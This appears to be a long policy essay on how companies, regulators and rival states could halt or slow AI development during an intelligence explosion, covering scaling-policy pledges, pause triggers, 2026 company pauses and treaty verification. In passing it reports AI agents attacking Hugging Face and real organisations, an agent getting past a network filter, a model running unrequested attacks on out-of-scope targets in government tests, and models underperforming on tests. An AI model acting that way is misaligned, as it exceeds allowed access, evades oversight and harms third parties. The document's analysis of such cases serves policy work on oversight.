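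Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 included a rule of this sort. The company committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, and at least every three months. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, larger than the gap between tests, so that training could continue while evaluators worked. Because the buffer was 1.5 times the gap, it would give evaluators about ten weeks if effective computing power doubled every four months, but only 18 days if it doubled every month.

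Tying tests to progress still fails if one training run produces a jump larger than the margin, since the first test of the finished model would come too late. Testing partway through training helps, as long as the dangerous ability appears gradually. Tying tests to progress also fails if a test takes longer to run than capability takes to double, if the measure of progress doesn't track the relevant ability, or if a model performs below its ability on tests. Where any of these seems likely, a regulator needs to set conditions before training starts or before a company uses the model internally.

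### How Anthropic changed its pause pledge

Under the 2023 policy and its early revisions, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards. It committed to pausing deployment and development whenever it couldn't put in place the safeguards a model required. In May 2025 it applied the third level to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. This led to stronger security and filters but didn't require a pause, because the safeguards were ready.

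Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the firm pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. In 2024, Karnofsky had imagined that regulators might turn well-tested commitments into rules in about two years. Instead, Anthropic weakened one of the best-known commitments before any government had copied it.

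Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. The company had also found it hard to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the test results were often inconclusive. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change.

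Chris Painter of METR told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. The exception for competition also means that when several developers are within months of each other, none has to pause, because none has a significant lead. A pause pledge matters most in that situation. Risk reports partly replaced the pledge, but METR judged that the August report understated how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated.

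By November, Amodei was asking for a similar trigger in law. According to Mynavi News, his last principle would let the authorities halt the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. This fits the company's argument that such a rule should bind everyone. For Anthropic itself, he wrote only that "we would stop" if the company came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, and he named no test or level that would show this. Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about the company's decision to delay training its next model, because outsiders can't check the original date or whether the safeguards are ready.

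### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also ranks dangerous capabilities by level. Under the first version, published in December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. If the risk was "critical", development had to stop. A 2025 revision put more weight on whether the safeguards were good enough, both during development and after release.

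The Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can, for example, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it declared Astra its first model to cross the threshold, and two days later it began a limited release.

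The trigger changed how OpenAI handled the model. OpenAI tightened its controls more than three weeks before it was sure, which is how a buffer is supposed to work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

But crossing the threshold did not delay the release or the next model for long. By early December, Mowshowitz was reviewing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had written the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and chosen the response. Astra also still had the dangerous ability. Filters restricted its use, but someone who stole the model's weights could run it without them. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with the filters off, it completed an unrequested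 attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February, less than seven months before it declared Astra Critical. A regulator that tested every six months and needed three months to respond could have been too slow. If it had last tested just before 5 February, its next test would have found the High model in early August, and the new safeguards would have been ready in early November, two months after Astra's release.

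## Deciding who may act, how fast and within what limits

The regulator in that example needed three months to respond. Regulators spend much of a delay like that establishing who has legal authority, hearing the company's side and writing an order that will survive in court. A government can do most of this work before a trigger is met. Legislators can write the response into a detailed statute, delegate the decision to an agency, give a president or minister emergency powers, or let a rule take effect automatically unless someone stops it.

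### Four ways to have authority ready

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| | Time from signal to action | Evidence needed | Route of appeal | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed statute | None if the law already covers the case, a year or more if it doesn't | Enough to persuade a majority beforehand | Courts | Companies lobby for wording that suits them |
| Agency powers | Days to months | A written case that the legal test is met | The agency, then a court | Industry or politicians steer the agency |
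| Emergency powers | Hours to days | Often only the leader's judgement | Courts, usually after the event | A leader targets one company or never gives the power back |
| Automatic rule | Minutes to days | A measurement that legislators chose in advance | A request to lift the halt | Companies game the measurement |

A detailed statute treats every company alike, and companies can read it in advance. But it covers only the cases its drafters foresaw. Statutes last longer when they require a result instead of naming a technology. Under a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, for example, the biggest AI companies would have to be able to shut down their most capable models, however those models are built.

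An agency can adapt faster. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June proposal from Anthropic's chief executive would let a government agency block or withdraw dangerous models, and he cites the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as an example to follow. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the aircraft's second fatal crash. It had the power to act sooner. The first crash had happened more than four months earlier, and China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Legal authority therefore removes only part of the delay, because officials still have to decide that the evidence is good enough. The FAA let the aircraft fly again 20 months after grounding it, once Boeing had changed the software and airlines had agreed to retrain pilots.

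American agencies have also become weaker. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) points out that the Supreme Court has let presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. This makes it easier for a president to steer an AI agency and for a company to beat it in court.

Emergency powers are the fastest powers a person can use and the easiest to abuse. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in November 1979. Rules that rest on such powers can also end abruptly. President Joe Biden's 2023 order used a Cold War law on defence production to make developers report large training runs, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

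The risk that a government will slow every company except a favourite is greatest here. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of its rival. A three-month halt that binds only the leader puts the rival a month ahead, even if the safety concern was real. Legislators can reduce this risk by making any order apply to every company whose models reach the same level. But an official who knows the companies' test results could still choose a level that only one of them has reached, so a judge who can see those results would have to check the choice.

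Automatic rules take the decision away from officials in the moment, so what happens when nobody acts matters a great deal. In 1984 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of deadlines for setting standards on treating hazardous waste. If the agency missed the last one, in May 1990, the law would ban companies from disposing of the remaining untreated waste on land. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time, and the agency finished them.

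The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework that has the opposite default. The government's AI testing centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it couldn't block any of them, and developers could go ahead without an evaluation if the centre missed its deadline. As a hypothetical example, a centre with two teams that each need six weeks per model could test about 17 models a year. If five developers each released five models a year, about eight would go out untested. Developers would then benefit from the centre being short of staff.

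### Circuit breakers on the stock market

The best-developed automatic halt is the circuit breaker on American stock exchanges, introduced in 1988 after the crash of October 1987. Trading stops nationwide for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Traders know these thresholds in advance, and nobody has to judge whether a fall is dangerous or decide when trading restarts.

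The 7% halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as Covid-19 spread. On three of those days it came within minutes of the opening. Trading restarted each time, and the index never fell as far as the 13% level, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the system had worked as intended. The halts didn't end the fall, and on three of the four days the index closed below its level when trading stopped. They gave people time to work out what was happening, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

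The original American rule for halting stock trading set its limit in Dow Jones points instead of percentages. By October 1997, when the rule first stopped trading, the index had risen so far that a fall of only about 4.5% triggered it. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. An AI limit fixed at 10^25 training operations similarly becomes outdated as software improves.

In January 2016, China introduced stock market circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the two levels were so close, traders who saw the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system. A developer that expected a halt might likewise rush to finish a training run.

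In an AI version, a developer might have to stop using its newest model for AI research for 14 days whenever two of the three triggers in the earlier example went off. The halt would then end unless an agency gave written reasons for extending it. If officials checked the triggers once a month and each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer would face at least one needless halt in 46% of years. On average, it would lose about eight days of research with its newest model each year. A sceptic might accept that loss more readily than a halt with no fixed length.

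The comparison fails in several ways. Everyone can see share prices every second, while METR needed eleven weeks and private data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Exchanges can stop all trading at once, but no authority controls every data centre, and a company that stops may fall behind a foreign rival that doesn't. Fifteen minutes is enough for traders to read the news and find new buyers, but two weeks might not be enough to find out why a model misbehaves, let alone fix it. An automatic halt for AI can therefore allow time for a decision, but someone still has to make it before the halt ends.

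### How quickly companies stopped in 2026

Companies paused some of their own work several times in 2026, which gives some evidence on response times. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI also noticed only after the attack that its models had been able to use a shared message board during months of training.

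OpenAI then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It examined each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A second reason for the pause was early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company gave no timetable for resuming the suspended work on Astra, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

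The company also set itself a much faster standard. Its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The response would take about an hour instead of nine days. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by whatever OpenAI monitors. The time limits start only when a monitor detects something, so the standard does not cover behaviour that the monitors miss.

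A month later OpenAI paused again. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

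Anthropic took longer to disclose its own problems. On 30 July it said three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some from as early as April. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Anthropic's delay in training its next model was different because no incident prompted it. The Straits Times reports that the company moved the start from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

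| Pause | What set it off | Time to discovery or disclosure | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Attack on Hugging Face, then early evidence about Astra | Nine days from the start of the attack to discovery | Safer environments, approved one workload at a time |
| OpenAI, September | Agent got past a network filter | At most five days to the wider pause | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
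| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during tests | Up to about four months to disclosure | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Anthropic, November | A precaution, with no incident | Not applicable | Enough progress on safety and security by January |

Each time, the company decided when to stop and when to restart. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The pauses show that a company can stop dangerous work within days of noticing it, faster than almost any government could. In the summer cases, much of the known delay came before anyone outside the company knew whose models were responsible, so a faster legal procedure would have saved little time. None of the published restart conditions was precise enough for an outsider to check.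 It may be best for companies to stop work within the hour and for a public authority to decide within weeks whether they may restart.

### What governments can do now

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

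The Commission can intervene without new legislation, but it must first build a case, and the act sets no deadline for an evaluation. The Commission's strongest powers also concern models on the European market. The act has no provision designed to halt a training run in California within a day, so a model that a company used only for its own research could do most of its damage before the Commission finished its work.

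At the federal level, the United States relies mainly on promises from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of both. One of the accord's aims is that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

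The accord is not legally enforceable, though it leaves open whether its measures could become law. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the head of Microsoft attended but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If an auditor found a serious problem, the company's own board committee would decide how to respond.

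The government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), runs voluntary tests. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. She also objects that it is part of the Commerce Department, which she accuses of delaying a chip-smuggling case for a year.

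Congress could change this, but probably not quickly. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that wants much stronger AI rules. If all 56 Democratic senators supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

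Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organisation's podcast, sees four ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could pass measures both parties already like, such as stronger protection against theft of model weights. It could attach funding for CAISSI to a defence or budget bill that a president can't easily reject. Senators could refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI they thought badly wrong, and committees could make company staff answer questions under oath. None of these alone would give anyone the power to halt a training run. Wiblin thinks passing a law strong enough to slow the race would take another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face attack.

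States could move sooner. An expert report commissioned by California's governor proposes requiring large developers to prove that their shutdown mechanism works and giving the state power to order a dangerous model shut down. Companies may lobby Congress to block such laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, cited in Common Dreams, says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would override some state AI laws. The bill would also let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

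### Three proposals for faster control

Amodei and Kornbluh both published plans for binding rules on 30 November. Amodei's five principles cover risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before new models help build their successors, and minimum safety standards that rise with capability. The government would have to follow a defined procedure before blocking a model's release, training or internal use, "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted by Lifland). An agency such as CAISSI would set the capability thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that Amodei gives no figures for them. States could add stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

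Amodei also wants governments to legalize some voluntary coordination between AI companies. Competition law could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel, so in his first essay he suggested limited exemptions for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Such an exemption could let companies pause together within days, while a law was still in committee. It would need close supervision, since companies could use the same meetings to divide up the market.

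Kornbluh trusts agencies less and puts more of the plan in the statute. She wants Congress to give an expert agency specific duties, its own funding and firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if it misses them. Developers would have to prove to independent testers that a model met the standards. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules, which would matter if a president told the agency not to enforce them. She cites a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

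Private lawsuits are slow, and six months may be a long time if AI progress jumps suddenly, but Kornbluh's defaults would already be in place. The hardest part is choosing those defaults. If a missed deadline blocked every new model, an agency could stop the industry by doing nothing. If a missed deadline let every model through, companies would have no reason to help the agency finish its work.

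Chan and colleagues suggest a narrower tool, which is to work with developers and data centre operators to prepare ways to pause specific AI research workloads. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips to serve customers, 30% for training and other research, and 10% for agents that do research automatically. An order to switch off only the agents would not interrupt service to hospitals and businesses. Because the order would be less disruptive than a full shutdown, officials might be willing to issue it on weaker evidence. OpenAI's workload-by-workload restart in August shows that a company can separate its work in this way, at least internally. An outside authority would find the work harder to separate, since a company could label research agents as customer service or move the work to another country.

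These measures may not delay AI progress by much. Lifland's group estimated the effect of Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait, assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. In the median estimate, AI would become able to fully automate AI research about two months later than it otherwise would, and to do nearly all office work 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout the acceleration, would delay these abilities by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of the next model would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and the group wants a much longer slowdown.

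Critics also disagree about whether an agency could judge safety. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case approval will fail because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do. They fear companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Their organisation would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure. Amodei prefers to judge models by their capabilities and safeguards, because a cap slows safe work as well as dangerous work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's list but doubts that its tests and reports would restrain a company that treated them as a formality.

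Some decisions may be too important for an agency or a company to make. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggested a constitutional convention of 1,000 people from around the world to decide how to handle the rest of an intelligence explosion. Its first round would last a year. On the accelerating path in the earlier worked example, software would be about 13 times better by the end of that round. A convention would therefore need either to start early or to have AI development halted while it met.

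### Emergency plans and war games

Chan and colleagues want governments to write emergency plans for several kinds of extreme progress, including mass job losses, international crises and a loss of control over AI. A useful plan would name the official on duty, list contacts at each developer and data centre, and include draft orders that lawyers have already checked. Wiblin similarly argues for drafting laws now, because he expects that after a frightening incident, politicians who know little about AI will face a furious public and reach for a simple slogan such as "ban superintelligence". Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within 45 days of the September 2001 attacks, and much of it drew on ideas officials already had on file.

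War games are one way to find gaps in a plan. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies over several rounds that represent years of progress. They choose what to research, negotiate with each other and deal with crises that the organisers introduce. In a 2024 paper reviewing 43 games, the organisers reported that teams often raced each other, that some made international agreements that later came under strain, and that the theft of AI systems often mattered.

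The AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises while writing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of an intelligence explosion. Participants played governments, companies and AI systems. RAND's cyber-surprise scenario, published in March 2026, is part of a series of exercises in which players act as senior American officials and must advise the president during a fictional AI crisis.

These games are very little evidence of what would happen. The organisers decide how fast AI improves, what each side knows and which moves succeed. If they assume that AI research accelerates, players will face an intelligence explosion whether or not one is likely. Even the results of 43 games under the same rules mostly reflect those rules. Someone playing a president also faces no real risk of war or of losing an election or a fortune. *AI 2027* drew on its own exercises, so they aren't independent support for its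 scenario.

Crisis games are more useful for practising a response than for predicting events. Organisers could tell an official at three in the morning that a developer's AI agents had escaped, then time how long the official took to reach someone who could sign an order. If that took 20 hours, the plan would need changing no matter how likely the incident was. American exchanges similarly require large trading firms to take part in regular tests of circuit breakers.

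### Signs of a bad design

Any power to act will probably fail if no specific person or office has to use it. A law that lets "the government" act may leave departments waiting for each other. The White House accord has a related weakness, because everyone with a duty to act works for the company, its board or an auditor the company has chosen. A good rule assigns the power to one office, sets a deadline and specifies who takes over if that office doesn't respond. The office also needs enough staff to meet the deadline, or developers could go ahead simply because it ran out of time.

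A halt without a restart rule tends to become permanent or meaningless. Under the bill from Sanders and Casar, the pause would continue by default if Congress couldn't agree on federal rules. OpenAI's September condition for resuming was confidence in its own safeguards, which the company could declare at any time. A better rule might let work resume once outside testers had failed to reproduce the problem in a set number of attempts, and give the company a hearing date if they did reproduce it.

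The power also needs its own expiry date, separate from those of individual orders. To keep it from lapsing in the middle of an intelligence explosion, legislators could have it extend automatically while an order is in force. An expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious review. Congress set many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent. The current stock-market circuit breakers were reviewed more seriously. They began as a trial in 2013, and regulators made them permanent only in 2022, after the exchanges had studied how they worked in March 2020.

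## Making agreements between rival states

A government can use the powers described in the last section only within its own borders. It can order its own developers to halt, and it can fine those that refuse, but no court or police force can compel the United States or China to comply. Each country will keep an agreement only while it expects to lose more by breaking it than by keeping it.

Secrecy is also a bigger problem between states. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme for about two decades. An AI programme may be even harder to judge from outside. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the images don't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or helping to design the next model.

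An intelligence explosion would also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two states follow the accelerating path in the earlier worked example, but one stays three months behind the other. The leader's software is twice as good as its rival's when the leader reaches month 9, about four times as good at month 15, and more than 30 times as good at month 18, although the model is unreliable by then. The gap would stay smaller if the rival could quickly copy the leader's methods, but a leader that expected this would have more reason to keep them secret.

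### Agreeing on what to watch and what to do

Rival states have made agreements before without settling how likely a disaster was. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. They only had to agree on what counted as a launch and what each side would do before one, not on the chance of nuclear war.

An AI agreement could work the same way. Two governments could count the chips in their largest data centres, use the same method to measure how much research AI does, and exchange the results every month. They could also agree on how to respond to specific events. For example, if an AI agent from one country broke into a network in the other, the government of the agent's country would have 24 hours to report the incident and stop the agent. If AI led more than 80% of the research at any developer,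 both countries would admit inspectors. Officials could sign this agreement whether they expect an intelligence explosion next year or think the idea is a fantasy. The governments could also have different reasons for signing, since one might fear losing control of its own systems while the other mainly feared its rival's lead.

A sceptical government may promise a halt too easily, though, because it expects never to have to carry one out. If the trigger is then met, the government will have to halt just when breaking its promise would bring the largest advantage. The experiments on collective action described earlier suggest that promises alone won't hold when nobody knows where the danger lies. The states therefore also need ways to detect and penalise cheating.

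### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its limits

In September 1987 about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists had warned since 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, but estimates of the eventual loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the loss at about 16% in 1979 and at 2 to 4% in 1984. In 1985 British researchers reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring, which no model had predicted. In 1987 scientists still disagreed about whether chemicals or air currents were causing the thinning, and the negotiators left it out of their calculations.

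The negotiators chose to limit the amounts of CFCs that each country produced and used, which governments could count. Richer countries had to freeze their use at 1986 levels from mid-1989, cut it by a fifth from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. Poorer countries got ten more years. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, which made staying out costly.

The treaty scheduled regular reviews of these limits and gave its members a quick way to tighten them. Expert panels had to review the evidence in time for a meeting in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Members could then change the limits for any chemical already on the list by an "adjustment", which became binding on all of them six months after formal notice, without going back to national parliaments. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, two thirds of those voting could pass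 the adjustment, provided they accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. Adding a new chemical required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

Better evidence arrived almost at once. Aircraft that flew over Antarctica in August and September 1987 found strong signs that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone, and an international panel confirmed this in March 1988. In June 1990 the members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In November 1992, just over five years after agreeing to the 50% cut, they brought the phase-out date for richer countries forward to 1996. That change became binding ten months later.

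| Feature of the Montreal Protocol | Would it survive a process lasting months? |
|---|---|
| Modest limits that tighten later | Yes, if states agree on the later steps in advance |
| Adjustments without a new ratification | Yes, but with days of notice instead of six months |
| A review at least every four years | No, reviews would have to follow progress in AI instead of the calendar |
| Majority votes that bind everyone | Probably not between two rivals, since each would want a veto |
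| Trade limits on countries that stay out | Partly, since few companies make advanced chips, but countries can use the chips they already have |
| Replacement products | No, because nobody has a safe substitute for the most capable AI |

The adjustment rule is the most useful feature to copy, but its timing would have to change, because in the worked example software gets more than ten times better in the six months after month 9. If both states have a veto, either could also block a tighter limit by refusing to meet. They could avoid this by agreeing that the limit tightens automatically when a measurement crosses a set threshold, and loosens only if both consent.

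Even negotiations as fast as those in Montreal would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. Formal talks on the protocol took nine months, and they built on a 1985 framework treaty that contained no limits. It then took more than 15 months for enough countries to ratify the protocol and bring it into force. States that want adjustable limits during an intelligence explosion therefore need to have a treaty in force before the explosion begins.

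### How states could check on each other

CFC factories were easy to find, and countries reported their own production each year. Checking a rival's use of AI chips is much harder. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined how states could do this for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They wanted methods that would work even against a government determined to cheat, without exposing its models, data or code to theft.

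Inspectors would have to check both the work a state declares and the work it might be hiding. For declared work, they would confirm that a model came from the data and code the state described and that it had passed any tests the agreement required. To rule out hidden work, they would account for all the computing done in known data centres and check that nobody had a secret data centre or a large number of chips scattered across many sites.

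Suppose a state declares that a data centre spent a month training one model. Inspectors use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the chips did in total. They rerun randomly chosen parts of the training on a small set of computers that both sides guard, and compare the results with the state's records. If the declared training accounts for only 90% of the total, the state has to explain the other 10%. With sensors that are accurate to within 5%, though, a cheat could still hide work that uses a twentieth of the data centre's capacity. (These percentages are invented.)

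Baker and colleagues describe six methods.

| Method | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but security problems remain and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware around the chips |
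| Sensors | Meters estimate total computing, and inspectors rerun samples of the work | Engineers could add them to existing chips, but they still need tamper-proof enclosures and ways to spot faked data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Also simple to set up, but staff may lie convincingly |
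| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | States already do this, but other countries can't easily check the results |

If fully developed, each method could provide enough evidence by itself, so a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the methods that rely on chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. Replacing the chips would probably take longest. A new chip usually takes two years or more to go from design to mass production, and data centres would still be full of older ones even then.

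A hurried agreement would therefore depend on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. These might expose a project that employed thousands of people, but they would be less reliable against a small, loyal team. An intelligence explosion would need fewer people as AI took over more of the research. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund verification research now. Besides Baker's report, they cite *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), in which Ben Harack, Robert Trager and others at Oxford examine the same problem.

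Better software would also make cheating harder to detect, because a secret project would need fewer chips. On the accelerating path, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only about five chips after 18 months, and monitoring methods designed for thousands of chips would miss it. An agreement that limited the size of training runs but let software research continue would therefore get harder to verify every month.

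Inspectors can only establish whether a state has followed the rules. If a treaty allows any model that scores below 50% on a weapons test, they can confirm the score without knowing whether 50% is a safe limit. Verification also creates dangers. Inspectors could steal secrets, and if the hardware that monitors chips could also switch them off, whoever controlled it could cripple another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch.

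### Sabotage, a long slowdown or a short halt

States might restrain each other without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a superpower would disable a rival's most threatening AI project before it was finished. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI, and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. A government has a motive to attack in either case, so it needn't decide which is more likely. Neither side gains by racing ahead if each expects the other to attack.

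*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories. Its historical examples include the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. For the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, each side must be able to see what the other is doing and stop it.

Both conditions could fail in an intelligence explosion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that advanced AI projects may become very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. States could then threaten only missile strikes, and relying on that threat would be dangerously unstable. The security that Christiano wants against theft would also keep saboteurs out. A government might also strike by mistake. METR needed eleven weeks and a company's cooperation to judge how fast that company's models were improving,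 and a foreign intelligence service would have much less information.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) proposes a negotiated slowdown instead. The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while states negotiate, and it prefers limits on the computing power used for research because inspectors can measure it. States would gain time to make AI safe without threatening to bomb each other. They would have to lower the limit regularly, because better software gets more out of the same chips, so an adjustment rule like Montreal's would be useful.

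The main objection is that such an agreement would have to last for many years while the reward for breaking it kept growing. The more the other side held back, the further a secret project could get ahead. If an agreement had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 35% chance of lasting ten years. An agreement that collapsed early would still have gained some time, but it could leave an honest state behind one that cheated. A long slowdown therefore needs the best verification, much of which doesn't exist yet.

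A more modest proposal is for the United States to commit in advance to halting AI development for a month at the start of an intelligence explosion, while an international convention drafts treaties. A panel of experts would use technical and economic indicators to decide when the explosion had begun. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal models. The treaties would cover further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and other matters that AI might suddenly make urgent. The convention could extend the halt if it needed more time.

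A leader more than a month ahead could pause this long and stay ahead, and by sharing decisions it might avoid an attack or a cut in its chip supplies. A one-month halt also requires less verification than a ten-year slowdown, because a state gains less by cheating for the shorter period. Governments that doubt an explosion will happen might offer generous terms, but those promises are the most likely to fail when the halt begins.

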